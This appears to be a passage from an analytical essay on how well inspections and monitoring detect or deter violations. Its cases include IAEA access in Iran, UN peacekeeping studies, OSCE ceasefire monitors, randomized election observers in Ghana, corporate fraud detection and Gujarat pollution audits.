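A government that demands an inspection risks public embarrassment, even when its suspicion is well founded. Suppose it is 70 percent sure that a state is hiding chemical weapons, and inspectors would find the weapons half the time if they exist. The inspection has only a 35 percent chance of finding anything. If inspectors find nothing, the probability that the state has the weapons is still about 54 percent, but the state can claim that inspectors have cleared it.

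In 1993, before the Chemical Weapons Convention was in force, the United States alleged that the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none, and China demanded an apology.

Fear of retaliation also deters members from using the power, because any member that does so invites a request against its own chemical plants or military laboratories. The convention's rules on shielding sensitive items reduce the harm, but a government would still have to prepare the site, brief its staff and explain the foreign inspectors' visit to companies. The accuser may also have to show other governments secret satellite images or hint at an informer to persuade them that a site deserves inspection, and the accused state can use that information to hide its activities better.

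Governments and inspectors have easier ways to pursue most suspicions. Governments can ask questions privately, share intelligence with the inspectorate or impose sanctions on their own authority. In states with the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can ask for complementary access. Such requests are routine, so the state can accept one without appearing to admit anything.

An unused power can still deter violations, because a state may decide not to build a weapons plant for fear of a challenge inspection. But the state has to believe that another government would request one. No government has done so in more than 25 years, so a violator has good reason to think a request is unlikely. A small quota of challenge inspections chosen by lot would keep the procedure in use, and those visits would not imply an accusation, though they would take some staff time. The members would have to agree to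 the quota, and they deliberately let governments decide when to make an accusation.

### Can inspection make a state less secure?

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) argues that verification involves a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to assure other states that the inspected state is not cheating, but what they see may also reveal its weaknesses or the location of its forces, which makes an attack more attractive. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can provide that assurance without compromising the inspected state's security too much. Where no such level exists, states keep arming even though both sides would save money by stopping.

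In an invented example, a state would gain 10 from sanctions relief under an agreement and lose 100 from a successful attack. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy its rival would raise the chance of a successful attack by 5 percentage points, an expected loss of 5, so the state accepts. If the rival is openly threatening war, the same inspections might raise the chance by 15 points. The expected loss is then 15, and the state refuses even if it has nothing to hide. It could accept a lighter regime that raised the chance by 8 points, but the rival might consider that too weak to detect cheating.

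Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had reason to suspect inspectors of spying. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspectorate that preceded UNMOVIC to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s may therefore have been partly meant to protect its leaders, although other governments took it as a sign of hidden weapons.

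Much of Iran's behaviour since June 2025 fits the theory. Iran has admitted inspectors to Bushehr, where they learn little that would help anyone planning an air strike, and kept them out of the sites that hold or held enriched uranium. It opened some undamaged facilities in Tehran in the autumn of 2025, after the fighting had stopped, and refused visits to two of them after the attacks of 2026. Inspectors had been inside Fordow a month before the first attacks, so Iran's earlier openness had not protected it either.

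Other facts fit that explanation less well. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, more than four years before the strikes, though sabotage and the killing of a leading nuclear scientist had already given it security concerns by then. The unanswered questions about undeclared sites are even older, and Iran could answer many of them without revealing where its uranium is today. It also ended the Cairo agreement on the day of a hostile vote, which looks more like retaliation than protection. Iran can also use access in bargaining. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

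Iran now has both security and bargaining reasons to refuse, so its refusal doesn't show which matter more. A lasting end to the war would make this easier to judge. If Iran still refused once an attack had become unlikely, the security argument would be much weaker.

Some forms of verification would ease the trade-off. Diluting the uranium on site, as the memorandum of June 2026 envisaged, would verify the stock and remove the main reason to bomb it. The agency could also confirm a total to the Board without publishing the location of each container, but the Board asked for locations in its resolution. Grossi has suggested revisiting the Cairo agreement and returning in small technical steps. Inspectors could start with places where the information is least useful to an attacker, though they would probably also learn least about the missing uranium there.

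### Is refusal itself a form of detection?

A state that turns inspectors away breaks a rule, and the probability of detecting that breach is practically 100 percent. The IAEA's Board does not need proof of diversion to act on it. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the Board can act on a finding that the agency is unable to verify that no diversion has occurred. Under the IAEA's statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council.

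Refusing inspection is much weaker evidence of a secret weapons programme when an innocent state would also have reason to refuse. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state has such a programme, and a state with one would refuse inspection 90 percent of the time. If innocent states refuse only 5 percent of the time, a refusal should raise the estimate to about 95 percent. If an innocent state under threat of bombing would refuse 60 percent of the time, a refusal should raise it only to 60 percent. North Korea's refusal in 1993 was strong evidence because the IAEA's samples already contradicted its declaration and nobody had bombed its sites. The attacks on Iran have made its refusal harder to interpret.

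Reporting can also be slow. The Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but delayed reporting the breach for fifteen months to give Iran time to cooperate, as the four Western governments explain in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). That finding concerned the undeclared sites, and the Board addressed the refusal of access to bombed facilities in later resolutions.

The consequences then depend on the Security Council. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions. In 2026 Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto new council measures. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

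In the inspection game, a weak penalty for refusing inspectors limits the value of every power of access. Suppose a violation brings a gain of 1, a detected violation brings a penalty of 4, and inspectors catch 90 percent of violations. A violator who lets inspectors in can expect 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. If the penalty for refusal is only 0.5, the violator can refuse and keep a net gain of 0.5. Better instruments or more staff would not change this choice. The penalty for refusal has to exceed the gain from the violation, and an inspectorate cannot set that penalty itself.

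## Do monitors and peacekeepers on the ground detect violations or prevent them?

Peacekeepers, ceasefire monitors and election observers often spend months or years close to the violations they watch for, unlike the inspectors whom Iran and North Korea turned away. Researchers have compared their numbers with killings of civilians and with electoral fraud. Most of this research measures prevention, meaning whether fewer violations happened where more outsiders were present, and very little measures what share of violations they detected. Missions also publish counts of the incidents they record, but these counts depend on both how many violations happened and what share the mission found.

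### Troop numbers and killings

*United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2013) studies whether peacekeepers prevent violence against civilians. It compares monthly numbers of UN troops, police and unarmed military observers in each mission with monthly counts of civilians killed in targeted attacks by governments or rebels in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. The researchers expected peacekeepers to protect civilians physically and to make attacks less worthwhile.

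Hultman and colleagues used a negative binomial model, a standard method for counts that are usually low but occasionally very high. More troops and more police were associated with fewer killings by both governments and rebels. On average, they write, several thousand troops and several hundred police reduced killings "dramatically". Blocq (2014) points out in a review, *The Effectiveness of Peacekeeping during Civil War*, that the estimated effect of police was more than ten times that of troops. He asks whether the killings happen mostly in the towns and villages where police work. If so, part of the gap may come from where each group serves, and replacing soldiers with police at the front would not bring the same benefit.

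The same three researchers later studied battle deaths in all African civil wars from 1992 to 2011 and summarise the results in a guest post for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*. Fighting between a government and any one rebel group killed an average of almost 22 people a month without UN troops and about six with 10,000 troops. On average, about five rebel groups were active in a conflict month with a UN mission, so the difference could amount to some 80 deaths a month in a single country. Extra police and observers brought no similar reduction, probably because troops are the ones who stand between the two armies.

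If each extra thousand troops cuts deaths by the same percentage, these figures imply a cut of about 12 percent per thousand. The first thousand would then prevent 2.7 deaths a month for each pair of opponents, and the tenth only 0.8. Returns diminish as they do in the sampling model, although the troops prevent violence and the sampled checks only detect violations.

Peacekeeping missions often have fewer troops than their mandates allow. When Hultman and colleagues wrote, South Sudan had about 7,800 of the 12,500 UN troops the Security Council had authorised. They suggest slow deployment by the contributing countries and a lack of consent from the combatants as possible reasons.

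### Why did unarmed observers go with more deaths?

In the 2013 study, larger deployments of military observers were associated with more killings of civilians. A likely explanation is that armed groups see observers as a sign that a stronger force may follow, and attack before it arrives, since the observers can do little to stop them. The UN may also send observers without troops to conflicts where it is unwilling to risk troops, and those conflicts may have been getting worse anyway.

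Better recording could also contribute. Researchers compile such death counts largely from news and human rights reports, and observers may make it easier for outsiders to learn of a killing. The recorded toll could then rise even if no more people are being killed.

The same effect would make troops look less useful than they are. If troops cut killings from 100 to 60 while the share that is recorded rises from 50 to 75 percent, the recorded toll falls only from 50 to 45. Better recording could therefore explain the finding that observers increase killings, but probably not the finding that troops reduce them.

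### Missions go to particular places

As with inspectors, a simple comparison of conflicts with and without peacekeepers will make peacekeepers look harmful if the UN sends most of them to the worst wars. It will make them look more effective than they are if they arrive only once both sides are tired of fighting.

Hultman and colleagues dealt with this partly by matching conflict years that had peacekeepers with otherwise similar years that had none, then comparing the two groups. They also ran versions of the model that compare each conflict with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries. Both approaches supported the main result, but neither can fully rule out that an unmeasured change, such as a secret deal between commanders, both let the troops in and reduced the killing.

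Country totals also don't show whether civilians were killed near peacekeepers. *Protection Through Presence* (Fjelde, Hultman and Nilsson, 2018), another study of prevention, therefore combined monthly data on where peacekeepers were in Africa with the place and time of civilian killings. It found that a local UN presence improved protection against rebels, but peacekeepers struggled to protect civilians from government forces.

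Fjelde and colleagues had predicted this difference, because peacekeepers can reach civilians only with the government's consent. A general who wants to attack a village can first have the road closed to peacekeepers. The local comparison has its own selection problem, because peacekeeping commanders choose where to put their bases. If they favour the most dangerous districts, the true benefit is larger than the estimate.

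*The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2020), a review of the field, finds a strong link between peacekeepers and reduced violence across numerous studies, despite well-known problems with peacekeeping. No single method of correcting for selection bias is convincing alone, but the same bias is less likely to affect comparisons of countries, districts and months alike.

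### Size and mandate in the same model

In peacekeeping, a "mandate" covers more than an inspector's legal powers. The Security Council's resolution sets a mission's tasks, duration and size, so size and mandate are partly the same decision. Researchers long concentrated on size because they had monthly personnel figures but no comparable record of tasks.

In *Introducing the Peacekeeping Mandates (PEMA) Dataset*, Di Salvatore, Lundgren and colleagues (2022) filled this gap for 27 UN operations in Africa between 1991 and 2017. They read 365 resolutions and coded 41 possible tasks, from disarmament to electoral support. For each task, they recorded whether peacekeepers were to monitor it, assist with it or provide security for it, and whether the Council requested or encouraged it. The five oldest operations began with an average of 5.8 tasks, compared with 20.8 for the five from the 2010s.

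Mandates also change during a mission. The operation in the Democratic Republic of the Congo began in 1999 as a small liaison team and had permission for offensive operations by 2004. In 2013, Hultman and colleagues included a simple measure of civilian protection mandates, but it appears to have covered only each mission's first resolution. As a result, they treated the missions in Burundi and Rwanda as having no such mandate, although both had one for much of their existence.

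Di Salvatore and colleagues reran the 2013 analysis with the same model and data and added their own measures of the mandate. They called a mandate "active" if peacekeepers were told to protect civilians themselves or help the government do so, and "passive" if they were only asked to monitor protection or encouraged to take part in it. When all killings were counted together, larger missions and active mandates were both associated with fewer deaths, but the results changed when killings were separated by perpetrator.

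| | Larger military deployment | Active protection mandate | Passive protection mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killings by rebels | Fewer | Weak evidence of fewer | No clear effect |
| Killings by governments | No clear effect | Fewer | More |

They suggest that rebels respond to the troops they can see, because a fighter in the bush may never have heard of the resolution. The host government has followed the negotiations over the mandate and knows what the peacekeepers are allowed to do. An active mandate can also put peacekeepers alongside the national army and police, where they can object to abuse.

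This is the closest peacekeeping research comes to directly testing numbers against powers, and the answer depends on who commits the violation. A state under inspection resembles the host government more than the rebels, since it will know the agreement's terms, and this would suggest that powers matter more than numbers. But the evidence is thinner than the number of conflict months suggests, because it comes from about twenty missions whose mandates changed only occasionally. The Council may also find it easier to agree on an active mandate where the government is already willing to protect its people. Di Salvatore and colleagues did not model how missions come to receive such mandates, which they considered far beyond the scope of a replication.

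The analysis also treats size and mandate as separate influences. In such a model, an extra thousand troops cuts killings by the same percentage under any mandate, unless the researchers add a term that lets the percentage vary. The sampling model suggests that numbers and powers make each other more valuable, but this analysis does not test that.

Very few studies examine mission size and detailed mandates together. *What Is in a Mandate* (Hellmuller 2023) presents a later dataset that also covers UN political missions, but uses it to examine how the UN authorises missions rather than how well they work. Peacekeepers may also leave mandated tasks undone. There has been little research on what they do after they deploy, which Uppsala University's *The Peacekeeping Activity (PACT) Dataset 2.0* records.

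### What the mission in Darfur recorded

The joint UN and African Union mission in Darfur, western Sudan (UNAMID), was among the largest of its time. The Security Council authorised almost 26,000 troops and police for a region roughly the size of Spain. The mission's mandate ended on 31 December 2020, according to UNAMID. A small unit, the Joint Mission Analysis Centre, collected reports of violence in a database, so Darfur is a rare case where researchers can examine what peacekeepers detected.

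*Counting Deaths While Keeping Peace* (Allard Duursma, 2017) compares this database with others that rely mainly on news reports, and finds that staff on the ground picked up violence that the news-based sources missed. Journalists had great difficulty reaching Darfur, which gave staff inside the region a clear advantage. The comparison gives no detection rate, however, because neither kind of source would include an attack in a place that both patrols and reporters failed to reach. The Sudanese government often refused permission for patrols and flights, sometimes to places where fighting had just taken place, and more peacekeepers would not have reached those places any sooner.

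The records also covered only part of the harm. *Evidence-Based Peacekeeping* (2010), an analysis of data on lethal violence in Darfur, leaves out sexual violence, robbery and forced displacement, as well as hunger and disease, which caused most of the deaths. Its data also start after the most intense period of the war.

Refugees from Darfur questioned how UNAMID gathered its information. Müller and Bashar (2023), in *UNAMID Is Just Like Clouds in Summer, They Never Rain*, interviewed Darfuris living in Chad and found that their understanding of the conflict differed in important ways from the mission's incident reports. A sheikh quoted by the Global Development Institute at the University of Manchester called the mission's questions naive and said investigators sometimes came two weeks after an incident. Another refugee said the peacekeepers met people at the sheikhs' houses, where anyone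 with good English could talk to them directly. Villagers who spoke no English, or who had a complaint against the sheikh, presumably found it harder to talk to them. People who fled to Chad may judge the mission more harshly than those who stayed, but a two-week delay would weaken any investigation.

The mission was also cautious about what it reported. De Waal (2014) traces this partly to March and April 2009, when fighting between the Habbaniya and Fallata peoples escalated in southern Darfur. He argues that good data let a mission compare warring groups' claims and counter-claims about such incidents with the overall pattern of violence. He considers the mission's reports an "under-utilized resource" and thinks a commander who ignores them will struggle to send troops to the right places.

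Caution can keep a mission from fully reporting what it knows. In 2014 a former spokeswoman accused the mission of hiding attacks by government forces. A UN review of 16 incidents found no deliberate cover-up but concluded that the mission had failed to give headquarters a full account of five of them. Peacekeepers had learned of these incidents, so staff shortages and closed roads do not explain the gaps in the reports.

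### Ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine

In March 2014 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine. Their mandate promised safe access throughout the country. From 2015 the mandate allowed up to 1,000 monitors, but the mission usually had fewer, with around 700 in its later years. Most worked in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, where Ukrainian troops faced Russian-backed forces along a front of more than 400 kilometres.

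The monitors published a report almost every day. They counted individual explosions and bursts of fire, so the totals were large, at roughly 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017 and 94,000 in 2021. Monitors heard many more violations than they saw, and they patrolled mostly in daylight. Fixed cameras near the front recorded some of the violations at night. The count could therefore rise when a camera was added or fall when one broke, even if the amount of firing stayed the same. The daily reports listed cameras that were out of order, so careful readers could take this into account.

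The reports also listed the roads, villages and border crossings that monitors could not reach. Most of these restrictions were in areas the government did not control. Armed men turned patrols back at checkpoints, and jamming disrupted the mission's drones. Mines also restricted movement, and after an explosion killed a paramedic on patrol in April 2017, the mission kept its vehicles to paved roads.

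Extra monitors could have covered more of the open roads, and cameras substituted for many night patrols, but neither would have opened a closed checkpoint. The restrictions also differed between the two sides of the front, so comparing the violations recorded on each side could mislead.

Changes over time are easier to interpret when they are large and sudden. Recorded violations dropped steeply within weeks of a new ceasefire agreement in July 2020. Restrictions on patrols would have had to tighten drastically in those same weeks to cause that drop, so most of it probably reflected a real decline in violations.

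The mission detected an enormous number of violations but had little power to stop them. It reported facts without formally assigning blame, and its reports did not trigger automatic penalties. Its presence may have restrained commanders who disliked publicity, but this is hard to test because the mission watched the whole front, leaving no comparable stretch without monitors. The mission closed in 2022 after Russia refused to extend its mandate, which required the agreement of every OSCE member.

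### Observers assigned at random in Ghana

Election observers are easier to study, because researchers can randomly assign them to places. For *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012), Nahomi Ichino and Matthias Schündeln did this during voter registration in Ghana in 2008. Party agents could inflate the register with ineligible people, for example by bringing them in from elsewhere.

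The researchers randomly chose which constituencies would receive observers, and then which electoral areas within those constituencies the observers would visit. They needed the first step to tell whether fraud had disappeared or moved to nearby areas. Constituencies without observers gave them a baseline for registration where party agents had no one to avoid.

Registration grew less in constituencies with observers than in those without. Within the observed constituencies, it grew about one-sixth less in the areas that observers visited than in the others. Some of the missing registrations seem to have moved to nearby areas. The researchers counted registrations instead of relying on observers' reports, so the smaller increase is evidence of prevention, not better recording. It does not show which registrations were false. Observers might also have put off a few legitimate voters, although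 those voters would have had little reason to register elsewhere.

Joseph Asunka and colleagues (2019), in *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, ran a similar experiment on election day in 2012. They placed observers at randomly chosen polling stations, covering about 30, 50 or 80 percent of stations depending on the constituency. Both fraud and violence fell at the stations with observers. Fraud moved to stations without observers in constituencies that one party dominated, while violence moved to them in competitive ones. Asunka and colleagues attribute this difference to party organisation, since moving fraud takes a reliable local network and moving violence takes much less.

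### What displacement does to the value of headcount

An invented example shows how far displacement can distort an evaluation. A constituency has 100 registration centres with ten false registrations each, or 1,000 in all. Observers go to 25 centres, where false registrations fall to four per centre. That removes 150 from the observed centres, but party agents move 90 of them to the other 75, raising the average there to 11.2.

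| | False registrations per observed centre | Per unobserved centre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No observers | – | 10 | 1,000 |
| 25 centres observed | 4 | 11.2 | 940 |
| All 100 centres observed | 4 | – | 400 |

An evaluator who compares observed with unobserved centres will find 64 percent less fraud at the observed ones, even though total fraud has fallen by only 6 percent. The evaluator has counted the displaced registrations twice, because they lower the figure at the observed centres and raise it at the unobserved centres used as the baseline.

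In this example, later observers prevent more false registrations than earlier ones, whereas in the sampling model each additional check adds less than the one before. The first 25 observers prevent 60 false registrations, or 2.4 each, and the remaining 75 prevent another 540, or 7.2 each, because there are fewer and fewer unobserved places for the registrations to move to. A small team can therefore look nearly useless even though a complete one would work well, so low overall results in a pilot project with a handful of inspectors may be a poor reason to give up on hiring.

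This depends on observers being able to go everywhere. Accredited observers in Ghana could in principle enter any polling station, so more staff could cover the stations to which fraud might otherwise move. If the law had put 20 of the 100 centres off limits, extra observers could have shifted fraud to those 20, as extra inspectors can shift violations in the inspection game.

Inspectors looking for hidden weapons programmes have a harder job than monitors in all these settings. Researchers could measure massacres and inflated registers without relying on the monitors, because massacres leave witnesses and anyone can check a register's total. A secret laboratory may leave no public trace for years. Partial success is also less useful in weapons inspections. Peacekeepers who halve the number of killings save many lives, but inspectors who find only one of two bomb plants leave the state with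 the other. Peacekeepers can also stand between a militia and a village, whereas inspectors can usually only report what they find.

Moving is much harder for a weapons builder. A party agent can send a minibus to the next village in an afternoon, but a state cannot relocate an enrichment plant each time inspectors change their schedule. It chooses the site once, already knowing the inspectors' powers. A before-and-after study of additional inspectors would miss this displacement, because the plant would have been outside their reach from the start of construction.

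## What else decides whether a violation is found and reported?

Inspectors may have enough staff and the right to enter a building, yet never learn that the building matters. They may also see a violation and leave it out of their report. In 2002 an exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, although IAEA inspectors had visited the country for years. In Gujarat, private auditors checked polluting factories every year and reported most of the violators as compliant.

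### Who brings corporate fraud to light?

Large American companies face several watchdogs with a legal duty to look for fraud, including outside auditors, who examine their accounts every year, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can investigate them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) asked how often these watchdogs exposed a fraud. They collected 216 cases of alleged fraud from 1996 to 2004 at companies with more than $750 million in assets, and read about 800 news articles on each to find out who had prompted the disclosure. For the energy company Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, although the press called an employee, Sherron Watkins, the whistleblower.

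In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's own management or board brought the fraud to light.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for medicines | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
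| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

If larger frauds count for more, the journalists' share rises to 24 percent, while auditors fall to 7 percent and the SEC to 6.

Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern partly by how easily different people can get information. An employee or an industry regulator may come across a fraud during ordinary work, whereas an SEC official has to search for it among thousands of companies. Rewards matter too. Under American law, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. Claims for these rewards are most common in health care, where employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

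Of the employees who came forward without a reward and gave their names, 82 percent said that they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. A channel that protects employees' identities, like the one the EU AI Office has opened for staff of AI companies, reduces this risk but does not pay them anything.

These shares are a poor guide to the value of legal powers. They count who started a disclosure, and an employee's tip may lead nowhere unless an official can demand the documents that prove it. They also leave out frauds that auditors prevented or that companies corrected before the public heard of them. But they do show that the SEC and auditors, despite their mandate to look for fraud, were often not the first to find it.

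### How much fraud stays hidden?

A list of exposed frauds gives no information about the rest. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the total amount of fraud using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. After the scandal over Enron, an Andersen client, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. These auditors had strong reasons to examine the books closely, as did journalists and short sellers hoping to find another Enron.

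The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that had begun before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen the collapse, so companies could not have behaved better in advance because of it. The estimate is a simple ratio:

normal detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

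Suppose 6 percent of the former Andersen clients and 2 percent of the other companies are caught cheating. If both groups cheated equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every case at the former Andersen clients, then 6 percent of companies in each group were cheating, and ordinary monitoring caught a third of the cheaters among the other companies.

The actual ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors helped to expose, 0.34 for accounts that companies had to restate, 0.47 for securities fraud of all kinds and 0.52 for SEC enforcement cases. Dyck and colleagues pool the first two to get their best estimate of 0.33, with an uncertainty range of 0.24 to 0.45. On this basis about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

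The result depends on two assumptions, one of which is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies to begin with. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest. From 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, the two groups were again caught at similar rates.

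The other assumption, that scrutiny exposed everything at the former Andersen clients, is too generous. If it exposed only 80 percent, the normal detection rate would be 0.8 × 0.33, or about 26 percent. One third is therefore an upper limit. The statistical basis is also thinner than the number of companies suggests, because auditors helped to expose only 21 frauds across both groups. The best estimate rests largely on 168 restatements, which companies may have made without having meant to deceive anyone.

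These companies all had annual audits already. The new auditors had no wider powers than Andersen, but they had reason to be suspicious, and a missed fraud would have embarrassed them badly. They probably also worked harder, since they charged more to clients Andersen had served for longer. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effects of information, incentives and effort.

### Tips in nuclear verification

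Nuclear inspectors usually get their nearest equivalent to an employee's tip from a foreign intelligence service or from political opponents of the inspected government. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told journalists in Washington about two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel, but in December the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published satellite images and argued that it was an enrichment plant. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, visited Natanz in February 2003 and saw about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant, next to underground halls built for tens of thousands more.

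The rules that Iran then followed did not require it to give design information about a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret was not in itself a clear breach. The breach came to light at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that the opposition group had named. Iran kept the IAEA from taking samples there until August 2003 and renovated the building in the meantime, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with undeclared uranium.

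No realistic number of inspectors could have found Kalaye by visiting Tehran's workshops at random. As in Iraq in 1991, though, the tip was of little use until inspectors had access.

A public tip also warns the violator. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, named the warehouse at Turquzabad in a speech to the United Nations in September 2018. Inspectors first took samples there in February 2019, so Iran had about five months to clear the site. They still found uranium particles, but after such a delay they might have missed a violation that leaves fewer traces. A private tip would have been more useful to inspectors.

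### When do governments share what they know?

Governments often keep intelligence about violations to themselves for fear of exposing an informer or the quality of their satellites. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that this fear keeps states from reporting violations they want exposed. An international body can ease the problem if it can protect the information while it checks and acts on it.

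In the nuclear case, a government can tell the IAEA in confidence which building to inspect. If inspectors find uranium particles there, they can report the particles without revealing who informed them. It is harder to protect a source when the intelligence itself is needed to persuade others. In 1993, the United States showed the IAEA's Board secret satellite images of suspected waste stores in North Korea to win support for a special inspection. The Board backed the request, but the images revealed an American intelligence method to the representatives of dozens of governments.

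Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and on every known case of suspected proliferation. They found that after the agency improved its protection of secrets, governments shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The increase in sharing follows closely from their argument, but the fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute because the Cold War had ended and the IAEA was gaining wider powers of access in the same period.

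If they are right, a safe room and a trusted handling procedure could raise detection more than new inspectors. The mandate still matters, because governments have more reason to share a tip with inspectors who can act on it.

### Biased tips and the neutrality of inspectors

Intelligence services watch their governments' rivals more closely than their governments' friends. In an invented case, the countries that supply tips have 100 rivals and 100 friends, and 20 states in each group have a secret plant. If tips reveal half of the plants among the rivals and none among the friends, an agency that relies entirely on tips will find ten plants, all in rival states. Someone judging by its record could conclude that friendly states never cheat, when 20 of them have secret plants.

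Even though every accusation in this example is true, the agency can lose the trust of the rival states, which see that inspectors come only to them. Carnegie and Carson point out that sharing intelligence gives well-informed states a subtle influence over an international body. Sharing intelligence also conflicts with the ideal of openness, because the accused state cannot examine evidence that the agency must keep secret.

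Tips can also be wrong or invented. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States gave the IAEA documents that seemed to show that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. On 7 March, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. An exile group that wants to bring down a government has a motive to exaggerate, and it may pass on material from an intelligence service that wants to hide its role.

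The suspicion can last beyond any single tip. Iran has long complained that the IAEA relies on Israeli material, and after the American eavesdropping linked to the inspections in Iraq, a government can easily present any well-aimed inspection as espionage. An agency can reduce the damage if it treats a tip only as a reason to look and bases its findings on its own evidence. Regular visits to places nobody has accused would also help, as would challenge inspections chosen by lot, but an agency short of inspectors will struggle to carry them out.

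### Better targeting with the same number of inspections

Domestic regulators can get much of their information from records instead of informers. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partner agencies inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee each year, so the choice of workplace matters a great deal. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied an OSHA programme that chose some inspections at random from a list of dangerous workplaces. The workplaces with the highest injury rates had rates two to four times the national average, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary of the project by the foundation Arnold Ventures.

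Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 percent reduction. This implies that the average workplace on the list would have had about 27 serious injuries in that time without an inspection.

The researchers then used machine learning to predict where inspections would have prevented the most injuries. By inspecting those workplaces, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections. Choosing the workplaces predicted to have the most injuries would have done nearly as well. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), an article by the same three researchers in The Regulatory Review, puts the possible gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, worth nearly $1 billion.

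OSHA usually ranked workplaces by their past injury rates. A factory with a high rate may just have had an unlucky year, or it may already have fixed the problem. Even an accurate ranking by rate can send inspectors to workplaces where they prevent fewer injuries. If an inspection prevents 9 percent of injuries everywhere, it prevents 4.5 at a workplace where 50 are expected and 0.9 at one where ten are expected, although the smaller workplace may have the higher rate per worker.

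OSHA would have needed at least twice as many inspections to prevent twice as many injuries with its old method, so in this case better information could have replaced doubling the number of inspections. But this is the upper end of an estimate from past data, and employers might have behaved differently if OSHA had actually switched methods. The estimate also covers only workplaces that had reported enough injuries to get onto the list.

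The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully, while missing firms that report their injuries inaccurately and firms whose dangers have not yet seriously hurt anyone. An algorithm trained on employers' own reports can have the same fault. Better targeting is therefore likely to help less where the inspected party controls the data and has something to hide.

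Johnson, Levine and Toffel concede that an algorithm that nobody can understand raises concerns about transparency and fairness. An employer may reasonably ask why inspectors visited its factory and not a competitor's. Publishing the exact rule would answer the question but also show employers how to avoid a visit.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

Information about where to look is of little use if the inspector has a reason to ignore violations. In a study of corporate fraud, Dyck and colleagues found that 50 percent of auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with 14 to 15 percent of those who had audited a fraudulent company without exposing it. They found no significant sign that the auditors who exposed fraud won new clients to make up for the loss.

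Pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same difficulty. The state required a yearly independent environmental audit from plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as some AI companies do with the outside evaluators who test their models. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

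Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, roughly half of which stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Technicians from independent agencies measured emissions again at a random sample of the plants, soon after the auditor's visit.
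- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

The auditors' powers did not change. They could enter the same plants and take the same measurements as before, and they still reported to the state's Pollution Control Board.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust from chimneys), but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors therefore reported at most about one violator in eight, even though they were supposed to visit each of these plants every year. Doubling the number of such audits would also have doubled the number of false readings.

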